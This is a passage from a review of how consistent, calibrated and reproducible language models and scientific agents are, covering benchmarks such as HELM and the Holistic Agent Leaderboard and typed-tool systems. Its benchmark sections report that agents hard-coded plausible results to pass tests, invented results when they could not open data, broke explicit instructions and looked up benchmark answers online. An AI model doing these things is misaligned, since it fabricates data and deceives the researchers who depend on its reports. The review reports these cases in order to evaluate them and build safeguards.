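The grouping can go wrong when answers differ in detail. When some answers gave the exact date a television service started and others gave only the year, the method treated them as disagreeing. A laboratory would have the same problem with "heat to 80°C" and "heat to 80°C for ten minutes". The longer instruction implies the shorter one but not the reverse, so the method counts them as different. This is a false alarm only if the heating time doesn't matter.

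Long answers need an extra step because two good protocols may cover different details. Farquhar and colleagues split each answer into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer those questions again. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this method detected false claims better than asking the model to check them.

Sampling this many answers takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance. A laboratory that runs its model deterministically has to turn sampling back on for this check, because identical answers always give zero entropy, however uncertain the model is.

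Müller and colleagues tested a similar method on long scientific answers. Their confidence score was the share of ten responses that reached the same conclusion. This was the only well-calibrated method of the four they tested on long answers. The others were the model's stated confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer being true, and a score built from token probabilities.

### Errors that the model repeats every time

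Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses systematic mistakes, such as those a model learns from false statements in its training data. In the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the study, Farquhar described confident, systematic failures as the most dangerous kind.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by sampling 15 answers per question in addition to the greedy one. It separated errors that had the same meaning in all 16 answers from those that varied, then tested how well each method could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

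| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Detector trained on the model's internal values | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same detector with a second model's internal values added | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance at detecting repeated errors. Those errors have almost no entropy by definition, while some correct answers vary a little and so look more doubtful. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

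When a model uses reasoning, repeating a question may expose a smaller share of its errors. Althoubi compared pairs of wrong answers to the same question from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the two answers matched 77% of the time with reasoning on and 65% with it off. The models also made far fewer errors with reasoning on, so this is not a reason to turn it off.

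Althoubi also cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. This seems to contradict the good calibration that Müller and colleagues found. The difference may be partly because Müller and colleagues had models judge each answer option separately as correct or incorrect, rather than choose one of four. Ding's figure is also uncertain, because it comes from runs that students submitted without recording the exact model version. But even a well-calibrated model can repeat an error in every run. If a model is right on 95% of the questions where all ten runs agree, it gives the same wrong answer ten times on the other 5%, and agreement alone can't identify those questions.

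A second model from another company can catch some of these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. More recently, however, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, possibly because their training data overlapped. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) also cites Ding's finding that confident errors recur across providers.

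Disagreement is therefore a good reason to stop and check, but agreement alone is not enough to approve an important step. GPT-5.1 repeated its mistake about the platinum compound in the catalyst search, so a better check would have been ordinary software that calculates the platinum content from the chemical formula.

### Which tasks people expect to be easy

People predict a model's failures by judging how hard a task looks. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works with 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting text. They used surveys to put the tasks on a common scale of how difficult people expected them to be.

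Models failed more often on tasks that people expected to be harder. But the larger models trained to follow instructions improved mainly on hard tasks and still made mistakes on easy ones. A model might add two 50-digit numbers correctly and then fail to add 3,913 and 92. Users could safely assume success at almost no level of difficulty, except with GPT-4 on science questions.

The older models often gave no usable answer when they failed, which made the failure obvious. The newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and people who checked the answers frequently accepted it. Even with human checking, only easy additions and many of the anagrams were reasonably safe. Sending doubtful tasks to a person may therefore miss errors if that person only reads the model's answer. These models predate today's reasoning models and did not use tools such as calculators, so the study is a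 poor guide to which easy tasks a current model will fail.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

Later work replaced the single scale of difficulty with many. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate each task on 18 scales from 0 to 5 or above. The scales cover abilities (e.g. logical reasoning), knowledge (e.g. of the natural sciences) and other sources of difficulty (e.g. how unusual the task is). GPT-4o rated the tasks using written descriptions of each level, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

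The ratings explain why a model can do well on one mathematics test and badly on another. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, had an ability of about 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, so it would solve about half of the tasks at that level. It solved 90.5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions that typically require a level of about 2. It solved 13.3% of the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, where the questions require levels of around 4 or 5 on some scales.

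To predict individual results, the researchers trained a simple statistical program for each of 15 models. The program used the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess to estimate the chance that the model would succeed. They tested it on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, always leaving the questions it had to predict out of its training. In the harder tests, they left out whole types of task or whole benchmarks.

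| What the program had to predict | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| New types of task | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Predicting with a model's average accuracy would give a discrimination of 0.5 in every row, because it assigns every question the same chance of a correct answer, as Model C does. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question matched the simple program on familiar tasks (0.84) but did worse on new types of task (0.79), and fell much further on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours per model, compared with four seconds for the program.

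On new benchmarks, the program ranked tasks about as well as Model D's scores do. This helps in deciding what to check first, but many failures would still get a high score. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reported in the preprint that the decline on new benchmarks occurred mainly with reasoning models, which laboratories are now most likely to use. They suggested that the collection had too few very hard questions to show where strong models fail.

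Once trained, the program can make predictions without running the model, so a laboratory could apply it before using any samples. But the published scales cover text questions and leave out robotics and images. A laboratory would have to add its own measures, such as the number of transfers in a protocol or the overlap between peaks in a spectrum, and record which tasks its model completed correctly.

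Those records have to come from closely similar work. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that performance varied widely between prediction tasks, even within the same dataset, and that a model's rating of its own skill from a task description was a comparatively unreliable guide to how well it would do. A model that predicts a polymer's melting point well may therefore predict its stiffness poorly, so the laboratory has to test both.

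## What do holistic benchmarks show that accuracy scores do not?

A holistic benchmark scores several properties of a model across many kinds of tasks. Researchers often measure accuracy, calibration and consistency in separate studies with different models, so a laboratory can't tell from those studies whether the most accurate model is also the most consistent. A holistic benchmark allows that comparison because it measures the properties together on the same tasks.

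### HELM's grid

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced holistic benchmarking with a benchmark called HELM. HELM is a grid. Its rows are 16 core scenarios, each of which combines a task, a subject area and a language, such as summarising English news articles. Its columns are accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team filled 98 of the 112 cells. Most of the others make no sense, because toxicity can't be measured when the model writes no text.

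Before HELM, published results covered 17.9% of these scenarios for the average model, and some prominent models had no test in common. HELM raised coverage to 96.0% for 30 models from 12 organisations. Every model received the same instructions and worked examples, usually five. The evaluation cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of GPU time for the open ones.

Testing every model under the same conditions makes scores comparable, but the choice of conditions can also determine which model scores higher. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science, Meta's OPT and an early Anthropic model were almost level, at 44.6% and 44.4%, when the software scored each answer option separately. When the prompt listed all the options together and the model chose a letter, OPT fell to 30.9% and the Anthropic model rose to 69.6%.

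### Calibration and robustness in HELM

Liang and colleagues measured calibration using the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers. On HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible ending to a short text, the two most accurate models answered about 81% of questions correctly but had calibration errors of 0.29 and 0.34. More accurate models tended to be worse calibrated on HellaSwag and better calibrated on OpenBookQA. A laboratory therefore can't infer calibration from accuracy, or assume that good calibration on one task carries over to another.

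"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" tested robustness by adding typing errors, changing capital letters and making other harmless edits, then counting each model's worst result across the versions of a question. A model that answered the clean version correctly and the misspelt one wrongly got no credit. More accurate models were mostly more robust too, but there were exceptions. On questions about stories, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third-highest accuracy, but its score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% with the edits.

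HELM did not measure consistency. The team ran each evaluation three times but changed the worked examples in the prompt each time, so the differences between runs are closer to a test of robustness. For 24 of 28 models, the gap between the best and worst run was typically below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on one set of questions, an OpenAI model scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with the three sets of examples.

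HELM also left out languages other than English, and none of its models used tools. Liang and colleagues chose not to combine the grid into one score because they did not think any single weighting could suit every user. They advised users to pick the scenarios and measures that match their own work.

Stanford has since added more leaderboards, including a medical one, MedHELM, which covers clinical decisions, clinical notes, communication with patients, medical research and administration. These tasks are closer to scientific work than most of the original scenarios, but MedHELM still evaluates what a model writes rather than what an agent does to a sample or an instrument.

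### Costs and shortcuts of agents

An agent can reach a correct answer after wasting money, breaking a rule or finding the solution online. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, therefore recorded the cost and steps of each run as well as the result. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. Three of the benchmarks are scientific. Agents must reproduce the computations in published papers in CORE-Bench Hard, analyse and plot data in ScienceAgentBench, and program scientific algorithms in SciCode.

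Higher accuracy was often expensive. On ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini 27%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Letting a model reason for longer did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Scores also depended on the software that supplies the model's prompts and tools. On CORE-Bench Hard, software written for that benchmark beat a general-purpose version in 9 of 12 comparisons, so a score describes the model and its software together.

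The team then had language models search the records of 1,634 runs for specific behaviours. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents had written plausible results directly into their programs to pass the automatic tests, which would count as fabricating data in a laboratory. On CORE-Bench and AssistantBench, a test of web research, more than 60% of failed tasks ended with an answer that broke an explicit instruction.

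Some failures were not the agent's fault. On the three benchmarks in this search, roughly 40% of the failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a missing file or a crashed browser. Kapoor and colleagues could not tell how many of these tasks the agents would have solved without the obstacle. They also found that the official software for one customer-service benchmark gave agents real test questions as examples, so they had to discard results that had cost about $1,000.

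The leaderboard provides little information about consistency. Some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model to run, so the team ran most evaluations only once and could not calculate margins of error.

### Repeating, rewording and breaking the same tasks

Some of the same researchers, at Princeton University, then ran a study focused on reliability. Rabanser and colleagues added safety to consistency, robustness and predictability, defining safety as how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. They drew on practices in older industries. Nuclear regulators set maximum response times for reactor computers, car makers test what happens when a sensor fails, and American aviation rules aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

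The paper uses two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the final version of the paper uses only the remaining 26.

| Property | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it |
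| Robustness to wording | Had GPT-4o rewrite each task five ways in a casual style, with typing errors and abbreviations |
| Robustness to faults | Gave each tool call a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout |
| Robustness to format | Changed date formats, field names and the structure of the data |
| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 |
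| Safety | Had GPT-4o search the record for broken rules and judge how serious they were |

The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest are Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The study does not include Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so its results describe agents as of spring 2026.

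### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The next table summarises the scores of the 15 agents on Princeton's online tracker, which uses the corrected formula for outcome consistency. A higher score is always better.

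| Measure | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome on every run | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy kept after tool faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept after format changes | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

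Agents chose similar actions from run to run but took them in different orders. On GAIA, their use of computing resources varied widely, and most agents' costs became less predictable as the questions got harder.

Calibration improved, especially in Anthropic's newer models, but discrimination generally improved only on τ-bench. Even on that benchmark, accepting only the highest-confidence answers hardly raised accuracy, except with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

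The tracker's most accurate agent solved 80% of its tasks, but its discrimination score was 0.54, close to random ranking. Its Brier score was 0.81 on Princeton's scale, where higher is better. It would have scored 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84 by stating 80% confidence every time. Three of the four most accurate agents would have scored better by always stating their average accuracy.

Rewording a task hurt performance more than faulty tools did, which Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive. But the faults were mild, because the test software in the published pseudocode retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. A fifth of calls fail at first, so the agent sees a failure in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of its calls. If each task took ten calls, about four in five tasks would have no visible fault, whereas the rewording affected every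 task. The results show that casual wording is a problem, but they don't show that agents could cope with an unreliable instrument.

The robustness scores can also miss changes that cancel out, because they compare only average accuracy. An agent might solve 80 of 100 tasks in their original wording, then fail ten of those and solve ten others after rewording. Its robustness score would be a perfect 1, although it solved only 70 tasks in both wordings. HELM's method, which counts the worst result for each question, would detect this.

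Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and therefore vary more. Another likely reason is that failing a task repeatedly also counts as consistency. The least accurate agent on the tracker solved 16.7% of its tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15.

### Weaknesses of the reliability scores

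Neither benchmark tests scientific work, and neither involves samples, instruments or measurement noise. An agent that handles airline refunds consistently may still fit the same spectrum differently from one run to the next. The τ-bench score is also based on only 26 tasks. If an agent's true accuracy is 70%, the random selection of tasks can give that score a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, however many times the agent repeats them.

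The comparison between older and newer models is also uneven, because reasoning models ran at their default temperature while other models ran at temperature zero. Some of the variation in newer models may therefore come from ordinary sampling, which the researchers had switched off in many older ones. The default temperature reflects what users of those models get, but the difference in settings makes slow progress in consistency harder to interpret.

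In the preprint's experiments, agents could also find the answers to GAIA. The correct answer was in a file that the agent could open, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went directly to websites that host the answers. Princeton fixed these problems for the final version, along with a bug that had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, so the old setup could lower scores as well as raise them.

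Errors in a benchmark distort measures of reliability too. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task correctly with high confidence looks overconfident. Removing the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks improved calibration for most agents but did not reliably improve consistency, since an agent can get the same incorrect grade every time.

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The tracker's top two agents score 0.87 and 0.86, but the second has higher outcome consistency (0.87 against 0.83) and higher accuracy (79.0% against 74.6%). A laboratory that cares mainly about getting the same result again would rank the second agent first. A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of scientific manuscripts, criticises the preprint for lacking guidance on choosing weights and points out that related measures may count the same strength twice.

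Predictability also depends partly on accuracy, because the overall score measures it only with the Brier score. A model that solves 98% of its tasks and always states 98% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.98, even though its confidence is the same on the tasks it fails as on those it solves.

Averages are least suitable for measuring safety. Rabanser and colleagues multiply how often an agent breaks a rule by the average severity, where a minor violation counts 0.25 and a serious one 1, and subtract the result from 1. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one with serious violations in 1% of tasks. In a laboratory, the first agent might mislabel some files, while the second might occasionally ruin an instrument. The researchers recognise this danger and keep safety out of the overall score, but the safety score is still an average. It also relies on GPT-4o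 to rate how serious violations are, which PREreview's reviewer considers an open problem.

### Do capable models become consistent anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs separate tests because agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. They accept that a model that is always right would not need these tests, since it would also be perfectly consistent.

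Their corrected results give the objection some support. The four most accurate agents on the tracker also have the four highest outcome consistency scores, averaging 0.84, compared with 0.69 for the other eleven.

High accuracy guarantees some consistency, because a model that makes few errors can't vary much between runs. Consistency is lowest when the errors are spread evenly over all tasks, as with Model B. If the average accuracy is *a*, outcome consistency can't be below (2*a* − 1)² when *a* is at least 0.5, and the average chance of five successes in a row can't be below *a*⁵. These limits apply to long-run rates, so results from a handful of runs can fall below them.

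| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Lowest possible pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 98% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | 0.995 |

Accuracy reveals very little about consistency at 80%, the level of the tracker's best agents, but nearly determines it at 98%, which models have reached on some scientific tasks. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take an expert up to about a day. The graders at first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

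A consistency score can add little to the accuracy score for calculations like these, but 50 problems are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate on similar problems runs from about 89% to almost 100%, so the chance of five successes in a row could be as low as 57%.

How much accuracy is enough also depends on how much harm a failure would do. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in the blog post *New Paper*, argue that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting needs 99.9 to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach this. They concede that their own trend, continued in a straight line, would bring agents to full reliability within about three years, but they expect slower progress because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.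 The physics results came out after this forecast and make it look too pessimistic for well-defined calculations, though not necessarily for long tasks with many tools.

Accuracy scores can miss inconsistency when a task has no single correct answer. In the stock-market experiment, trading volume rose if agents counted dollars and fell if they counted shares. A grader who accepted both definitions would have passed every competent analysis, so accuracy and outcome consistency could both have been perfect while the conclusions contradicted each other. The same problem arises when models choose the next experiment. To measure consistency in such tasks, evaluators have to compare the results themselves, not only whether they passed.

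### Which science benchmarks repeat their runs?

Few evaluations of scientific agents report enough repeated runs to measure consistency. Exceptions include Wiedmann and colleagues' astronomy and genomics tasks and Cissé and colleagues' simulated chemistry campaigns. The X-ray nanoprobe study and part of the atomic force microscope study also repeated tasks, but only three or four times.

Repeated runs don't always measure consistency, either. ScienceAgentBench gives agents three attempts at each task, but its main results use the best of the three. This is closer to pass@k than to pass^k, so it makes erratic agents look more reliable than they are.

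Cost is a good reason to limit repeat runs on some benchmarks. An average evaluation on Online Mind2Web, which tests website use, cost Kapoor and colleagues more than $450, while one on ScienceAgentBench cost only $13. At that price, five runs for each of the nine models would cost about $585, less than 2% of what the team spent on the whole leaderboard.

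## How can a workflow be reproducible if the model is not?

A laboratory can make the model itself more repeatable, for example by using deterministic inference or an archived open-weight model. It can also leave the model fewer decisions. The main design for doing this lets the model choose only a typed tool and its inputs, while fixed code does the analysis. A typed tool is a fixed procedure that accepts only inputs that match a strict specification, or schema.

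### From an interview to a result

FORTHought is a system of typed tools at the FORTH research centre in Heraklion, Greece. *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* describes how FORTHought's developers turned a doctoral student's routine into a tool. The student measures photoluminescence, the light emission driven by a laser in the earlier example of two fits. She records spectra at 21 laser powers to find the exponent *b* in *I* = *aP*ᵇ, where *I* is the peak's intensity and *P* is the laser power.

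The developers asked her thirty questions over two sessions. Seven of her answers contradicted the version of the tool they had already written, including these:

| Decision | What the developers had assumed | What she did |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the fitted peak | Lorentzian curve | Voigt curve, which suits noisy spectra better |
| Part of the spectrum to fit | The same at every power | Wider at high power, narrower at low power |
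| Peak intensity | Area under the fit | Height at the maximum |
| Outliers | Removed | Kept |

She had developed this routine over four years, but nobody had written it down. After the corrections, the tool's exponent was within 0.02 of the one she had calculated by hand.

To use the tool, she types a request in ordinary language. The model reads a short document called a skill file, which lists the available tools and her preferences. It then replies with a structured call that names a tool and its inputs. Software checks the call before anything runs. FORTHought's electron-microscopy tool, for example, accepts an input called "mag_label" but rejects "magnification". If the call passes, the photoluminescence tool opens the measurements, subtracts the background, fits each spectrum and calculates the exponent. The model then presents the numbers. The tool runs on her workstation because the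 original files open only in a licensed program there.

Eleven researchers used FORTHought over about six months. One of them logged more than 60 sessions, and analysing one set of measurements, which used to take her about two weeks, now takes minutes. The developers report very positive feedback, but they have not yet run a user study comparing error rates or working times with and without the tools.

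### The same analysis on four platforms

To test reproducibility, the developers exported one of her datasets and gave it to FORTHought and three commercial chatbots with the same request, four times each.

| | FORTHought | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Exponent *b* | 1.025 | 0.899 to 1.000 | 1.001 to 1.025 | about 0.24 |
| Standard deviation of *b* | 0.000 | 0.041 | 0.010 | – |
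| Spread in peak intensity | under 0.01% | 54.8% | 30.1% | – |
| Average time per run | 0:34 | 4:21 | 5:15 | 1:50 |

GPT-5.5 changed both how it subtracted the background and how many peaks it fitted. Claude's exponents look fairly steady, but in most runs it fitted the wrong feature of the spectrum, which nobody would notice by comparing the exponents alone. In all four runs, Gemini failed to convert the units of the exported data, so its fits were meaningless.

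The test was small, with one dataset and four runs per platform, and FORTHought's own developers ran it. The comparison was also uneven because FORTHought's tool already contained the student's method, while the chatbots received a plain request that didn't specify the peak shape, fitting window or background. Kumar and colleagues point out that performance should be attributed to the whole system unless tests isolate each component's contribution. Giving the chatbots the student's interview answers would have shown how much of the improvement came from specifying the method and how much from keeping the code fixed.

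### The variation that remains

FORTHought's developers split the variance of the result into two parts:

σ²_total = σ²_mediation + σ²_execution

The mediation variance comes from the model's choice of tool and inputs, and the execution variance comes from the tool. Only the execution variance is zero by construction, because the tool gives the same result, up to rounding, for the same data and inputs. For example, one of FORTHought's four runs differed from the others in the fifth decimal place of one coefficient.

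The mediation variance depends on how much the tool lets the model decide. Suppose a tool offered two fitting methods that gave exponents of 1.025 and 1.036, and the model chose the first in 90% of runs. The standard deviation of the exponent would be √(0.9 × 0.1) × 0.011 ≈ 0.003. Removing the option would reduce it to zero. FORTHought's developers found almost no mediation variance in their test, but four matching runs are weak evidence.

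*ChatSpatial* (Yang, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured the model's choices more thoroughly. The system offers more than 60 methods for analysing which genes are active in which parts of a tissue. Three small commercial models each received eight requests ten times, at a temperature of 1. They chose the same tool in all 240 trials, but each request was designed to fit only one kind of tool. The inputs they gave the tools varied more. When a model had to pick from a fixed list, such as a list of method names, its choices were 75.7% consistent on average, compared with 58.3% for inputs it could write freely. Consistency also depended on the model, with Claude Haiku 4.5 reaching 100% on the fixed lists and GPT-5 Mini only 58.3%.

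*Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes a system for controlling electron microscopes that has the same division. The software rejects physically unreasonable commands, such as tilting the sample stage by 95° when the limit is 80°. All 120 tests of the fixed software passed every time, while 12 to 15 of the 15 tests involving a language model passed, depending on the run. Dos Reis and Dravid used a simulated microscope, and they describe the limits as bounded execution rather than safety because a permitted setting can still damage a sample.

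Consistent inputs can also be wrong. In *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow*, Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) had models turn questions about human genetics into a short form listing populations, chromosomes and regions of the genome. Fixed code then builds the workflow, so identical forms always produce identical workflows, and an unnoticed error in the form produces the same wrong workflow every time. On 150 test questions, Claude Opus 4.6 filled in the whole form correctly 44% of the time. This rose to 83% when it could consult documents that listed, for example, the official code for each population. With the documents, every model was right on all questions that used official codes or common names. Most of the remaining errors came from questions that were vague, incomplete or deliberately invalid.

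### Checking a whole workflow

A workflow can fail even if every call in it is valid. Suppose an agent loads a dataset on alloys, trains a statistical model to predict their strength, and then uses that model to design an alloy that resists slow deformation. Each call has the right form, but the statistical model predicts the wrong property. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) proposes schema-gated workflows, in which nothing runs until software has checked the complete plan, including whether the output of each step fits the next. The user can discuss the plan freely with the language model, but the conversation cannot bypass the check.

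This also makes runs easier to compare. If the user asks to validate the results differently, the system reuses the earlier plan and changes one input. The two runs then differ only in that input, whereas writing a new program might introduce other changes.

The proposal draws on interviews with 18 industrial research experts, who wanted repeatable computations but also the freedom to try things out in conversation. Strickland and colleagues then had three language models score 20 existing systems from 1 to 5 for determinism and flexibility. Only two systems scored at least 3.5 on both. As the researchers acknowledge, the trade-off is partly built into the scale, because a system gets the top score for flexibility only if it places hardly any constraints on what the model can run. The three models' scores agreed closely, but that does not show they were accurate.

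Strickland and colleagues have not tested their design. They call testing it the most pressing next step, and a prototype is in development. Most of them work for Intellegens, which sells machine-learning software, and their interviewees came from its customer network.

### Checking a protocol before it runs

A typed tool can also carry out a bad protocol exactly as written. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a written protocol for errors before turning it into machine instructions. A language model proposes a small repair, and the system checks that it fixes the problem without changing anything else. The system makes up to 12 repair attempts. If the protocol lacks the information to settle a question, the system is supposed to ask a person.

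It then breaks the protocol into 26 kinds of standard action. For example, an instruction to add dye to every occupied well becomes a separate transfer for each well. Steps that a connected machine can perform become code, and people do the rest.

Li and colleagues tested the repairs on 2,000 biology protocols, each with one inserted error. The best version identified the type of error 77.6% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the same language model on its own. Its repairs scored 54.0 out of 100, compared with 35.9. The lowest repair score, 35.3, was for vague instructions such as "add an appropriate amount of buffer", where the right volume may be impossible to work out from the text. On 259 real errors from protocols by student competition teams, the best version identified 76.8% and scored 55.5 for repairs.

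Rewording a protocol hardly changed the standard actions, so this step makes the system more robust to wording. Turning the actions into working code was harder, and only 63.3% of the steps meant for machines produced code that passed the checks for the device. Language models did most of the scoring, and Li and colleagues have not yet run the protocols in a physical laboratory, so a protocol that passes LabCompiler's checks still needs an expert's review. The laboratory should then save the approved version, because the repair step uses a language model and could produce a different protocol next time.

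### Which variation other safeguards remove

Typed tools and checks are not the only options. A laboratory can combine them with the safeguards in this table.

| Safeguard | Variation it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the generated code and rerunning it | Variation from the model on later runs | Errors and arbitrary choices in the saved code |
| Recording versions, prompts and tool calls | None, but it helps to trace the cause | All of it |
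| Repeating runs and taking a vote | Some random errors | Errors that most runs share |
| Human approval | None, but it can stop a harmful variant | Whatever the reviewer misses |

#### Saved code

A laboratory can save an analysis program that a model has written and run it again without the model. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system that supports this by leaving scheduling, error recovery and record-keeping to Pegasus, an established workflow program. The model is optional, so the workflow still runs if the provider withdraws it.

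The laboratory also has to save the data, the software versions, any random seeds and the order of the steps. In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026) used an AI assistant to rerun published research on computer networks, molecular simulation and genomics. The assistant reduced the work by a factor of about four to six and was good at setting up software and fixing bugs. But people had to work out the order of the analysis where the original researchers had not clearly defined it.

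Saved code is one of many programs the model might have written. Any of the 480 attempts in Cui and Alexander's experiment could have been saved as a repeatable analysis, including those that silently dropped 56 records. Rerunning the code cannot reveal the omission, so someone has to read the code or compare it with an independent analysis.

#### Records

A useful record contains the model's version and settings, the full prompt, and every tool call with its inputs and output. If two runs differ, the record can show whether the model passed different inputs or whether the same inputs gave a different result. In the second case, the tool, the data or the equipment must have changed. The laboratory can also replay a recorded call directly, without the model choosing the tool or its inputs.

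The record should not rely on the model's own account of what happened. *CyberNeuro* (2026) describes a system for analysing brain scans. After each step, fixed code verifies that the program finished properly, that the expected files exist and are readable, and that the results did not come from a demonstration mode. This would catch some failures like those in Bertran and colleagues' early tests, where agents that could not open the data invented results.

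Self-driving laboratories need more detailed records because differences between runs may have physical causes. In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose logging every action from the model's proposal through the safety check to the device's response, and linking causes to effects. If a sample overheated, the log would show whether the model had requested the wrong temperature or the heater had malfunctioned. Each run would also have a list of its software versions, model, devices, calibrations and random seeds. Researchers could then replay the log to check only the commands, to run them in a simulation or, with human approval, to run them on selected real equipment.

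Most of this is only a proposal. Zhang and colleagues have built software that controls devices and stores commands, events and the data sent to and from the devices. They have not yet validated the full log format, the replay or the safety checks, and someone with privileged access could alter the current logs.

#### Repeated runs and voting

Repeating a run shows how much the results vary, and a majority vote across runs can remove some random errors, like those of Model B. But voting increases the error rate when an error is more common than the correct answer. If the model makes the same mistake in 60% of runs, a majority vote across five runs is wrong 68% of the time.

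In the photoluminescence test, all four Gemini runs missed the same unit conversion, so a vote would have been unanimous and wrong. Averaging can fail in the same way. GPT-5.5's four exponents were all below the 1.025 that the student's method gives, so no average of them could have matched it. A vote can also hide a defensible choice that only a minority of runs made, so the laboratory should keep the individual results.

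#### Human approval

A person should approve any step that the laboratory cannot undo, such as heating the only sample. In Zhang and colleagues' design, each device's description marks such operations. The system can then require a higher level of approval for them or block automatic retries after a failure.

Balis and colleagues' system requests approval twice, once after the model interprets the question and again when the workflow is ready. At the first approval, the reviewer can catch a misunderstanding before the system downloads any data. At the second, the reviewer sees the number of tasks, the storage needed and the expected running time. These figures help with planning but may not reveal a wrong population code. Approval works better if the reviewer sees the exact inputs and any later change requires a new approval.

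### Flexibility and its price

Developing a typed tool takes modest effort if the method is already settled. FORTHought's developers needed at most three half-hour interviews per tool and about an hour to write the first version. Most of the work was checking it against real data, because each mistake required a correction and another test. The electron-microscopy tool took about a day in total. Skill files take minutes to write, but the developers warn that a bad one is worse than none, because it can force the model to use the wrong tool.

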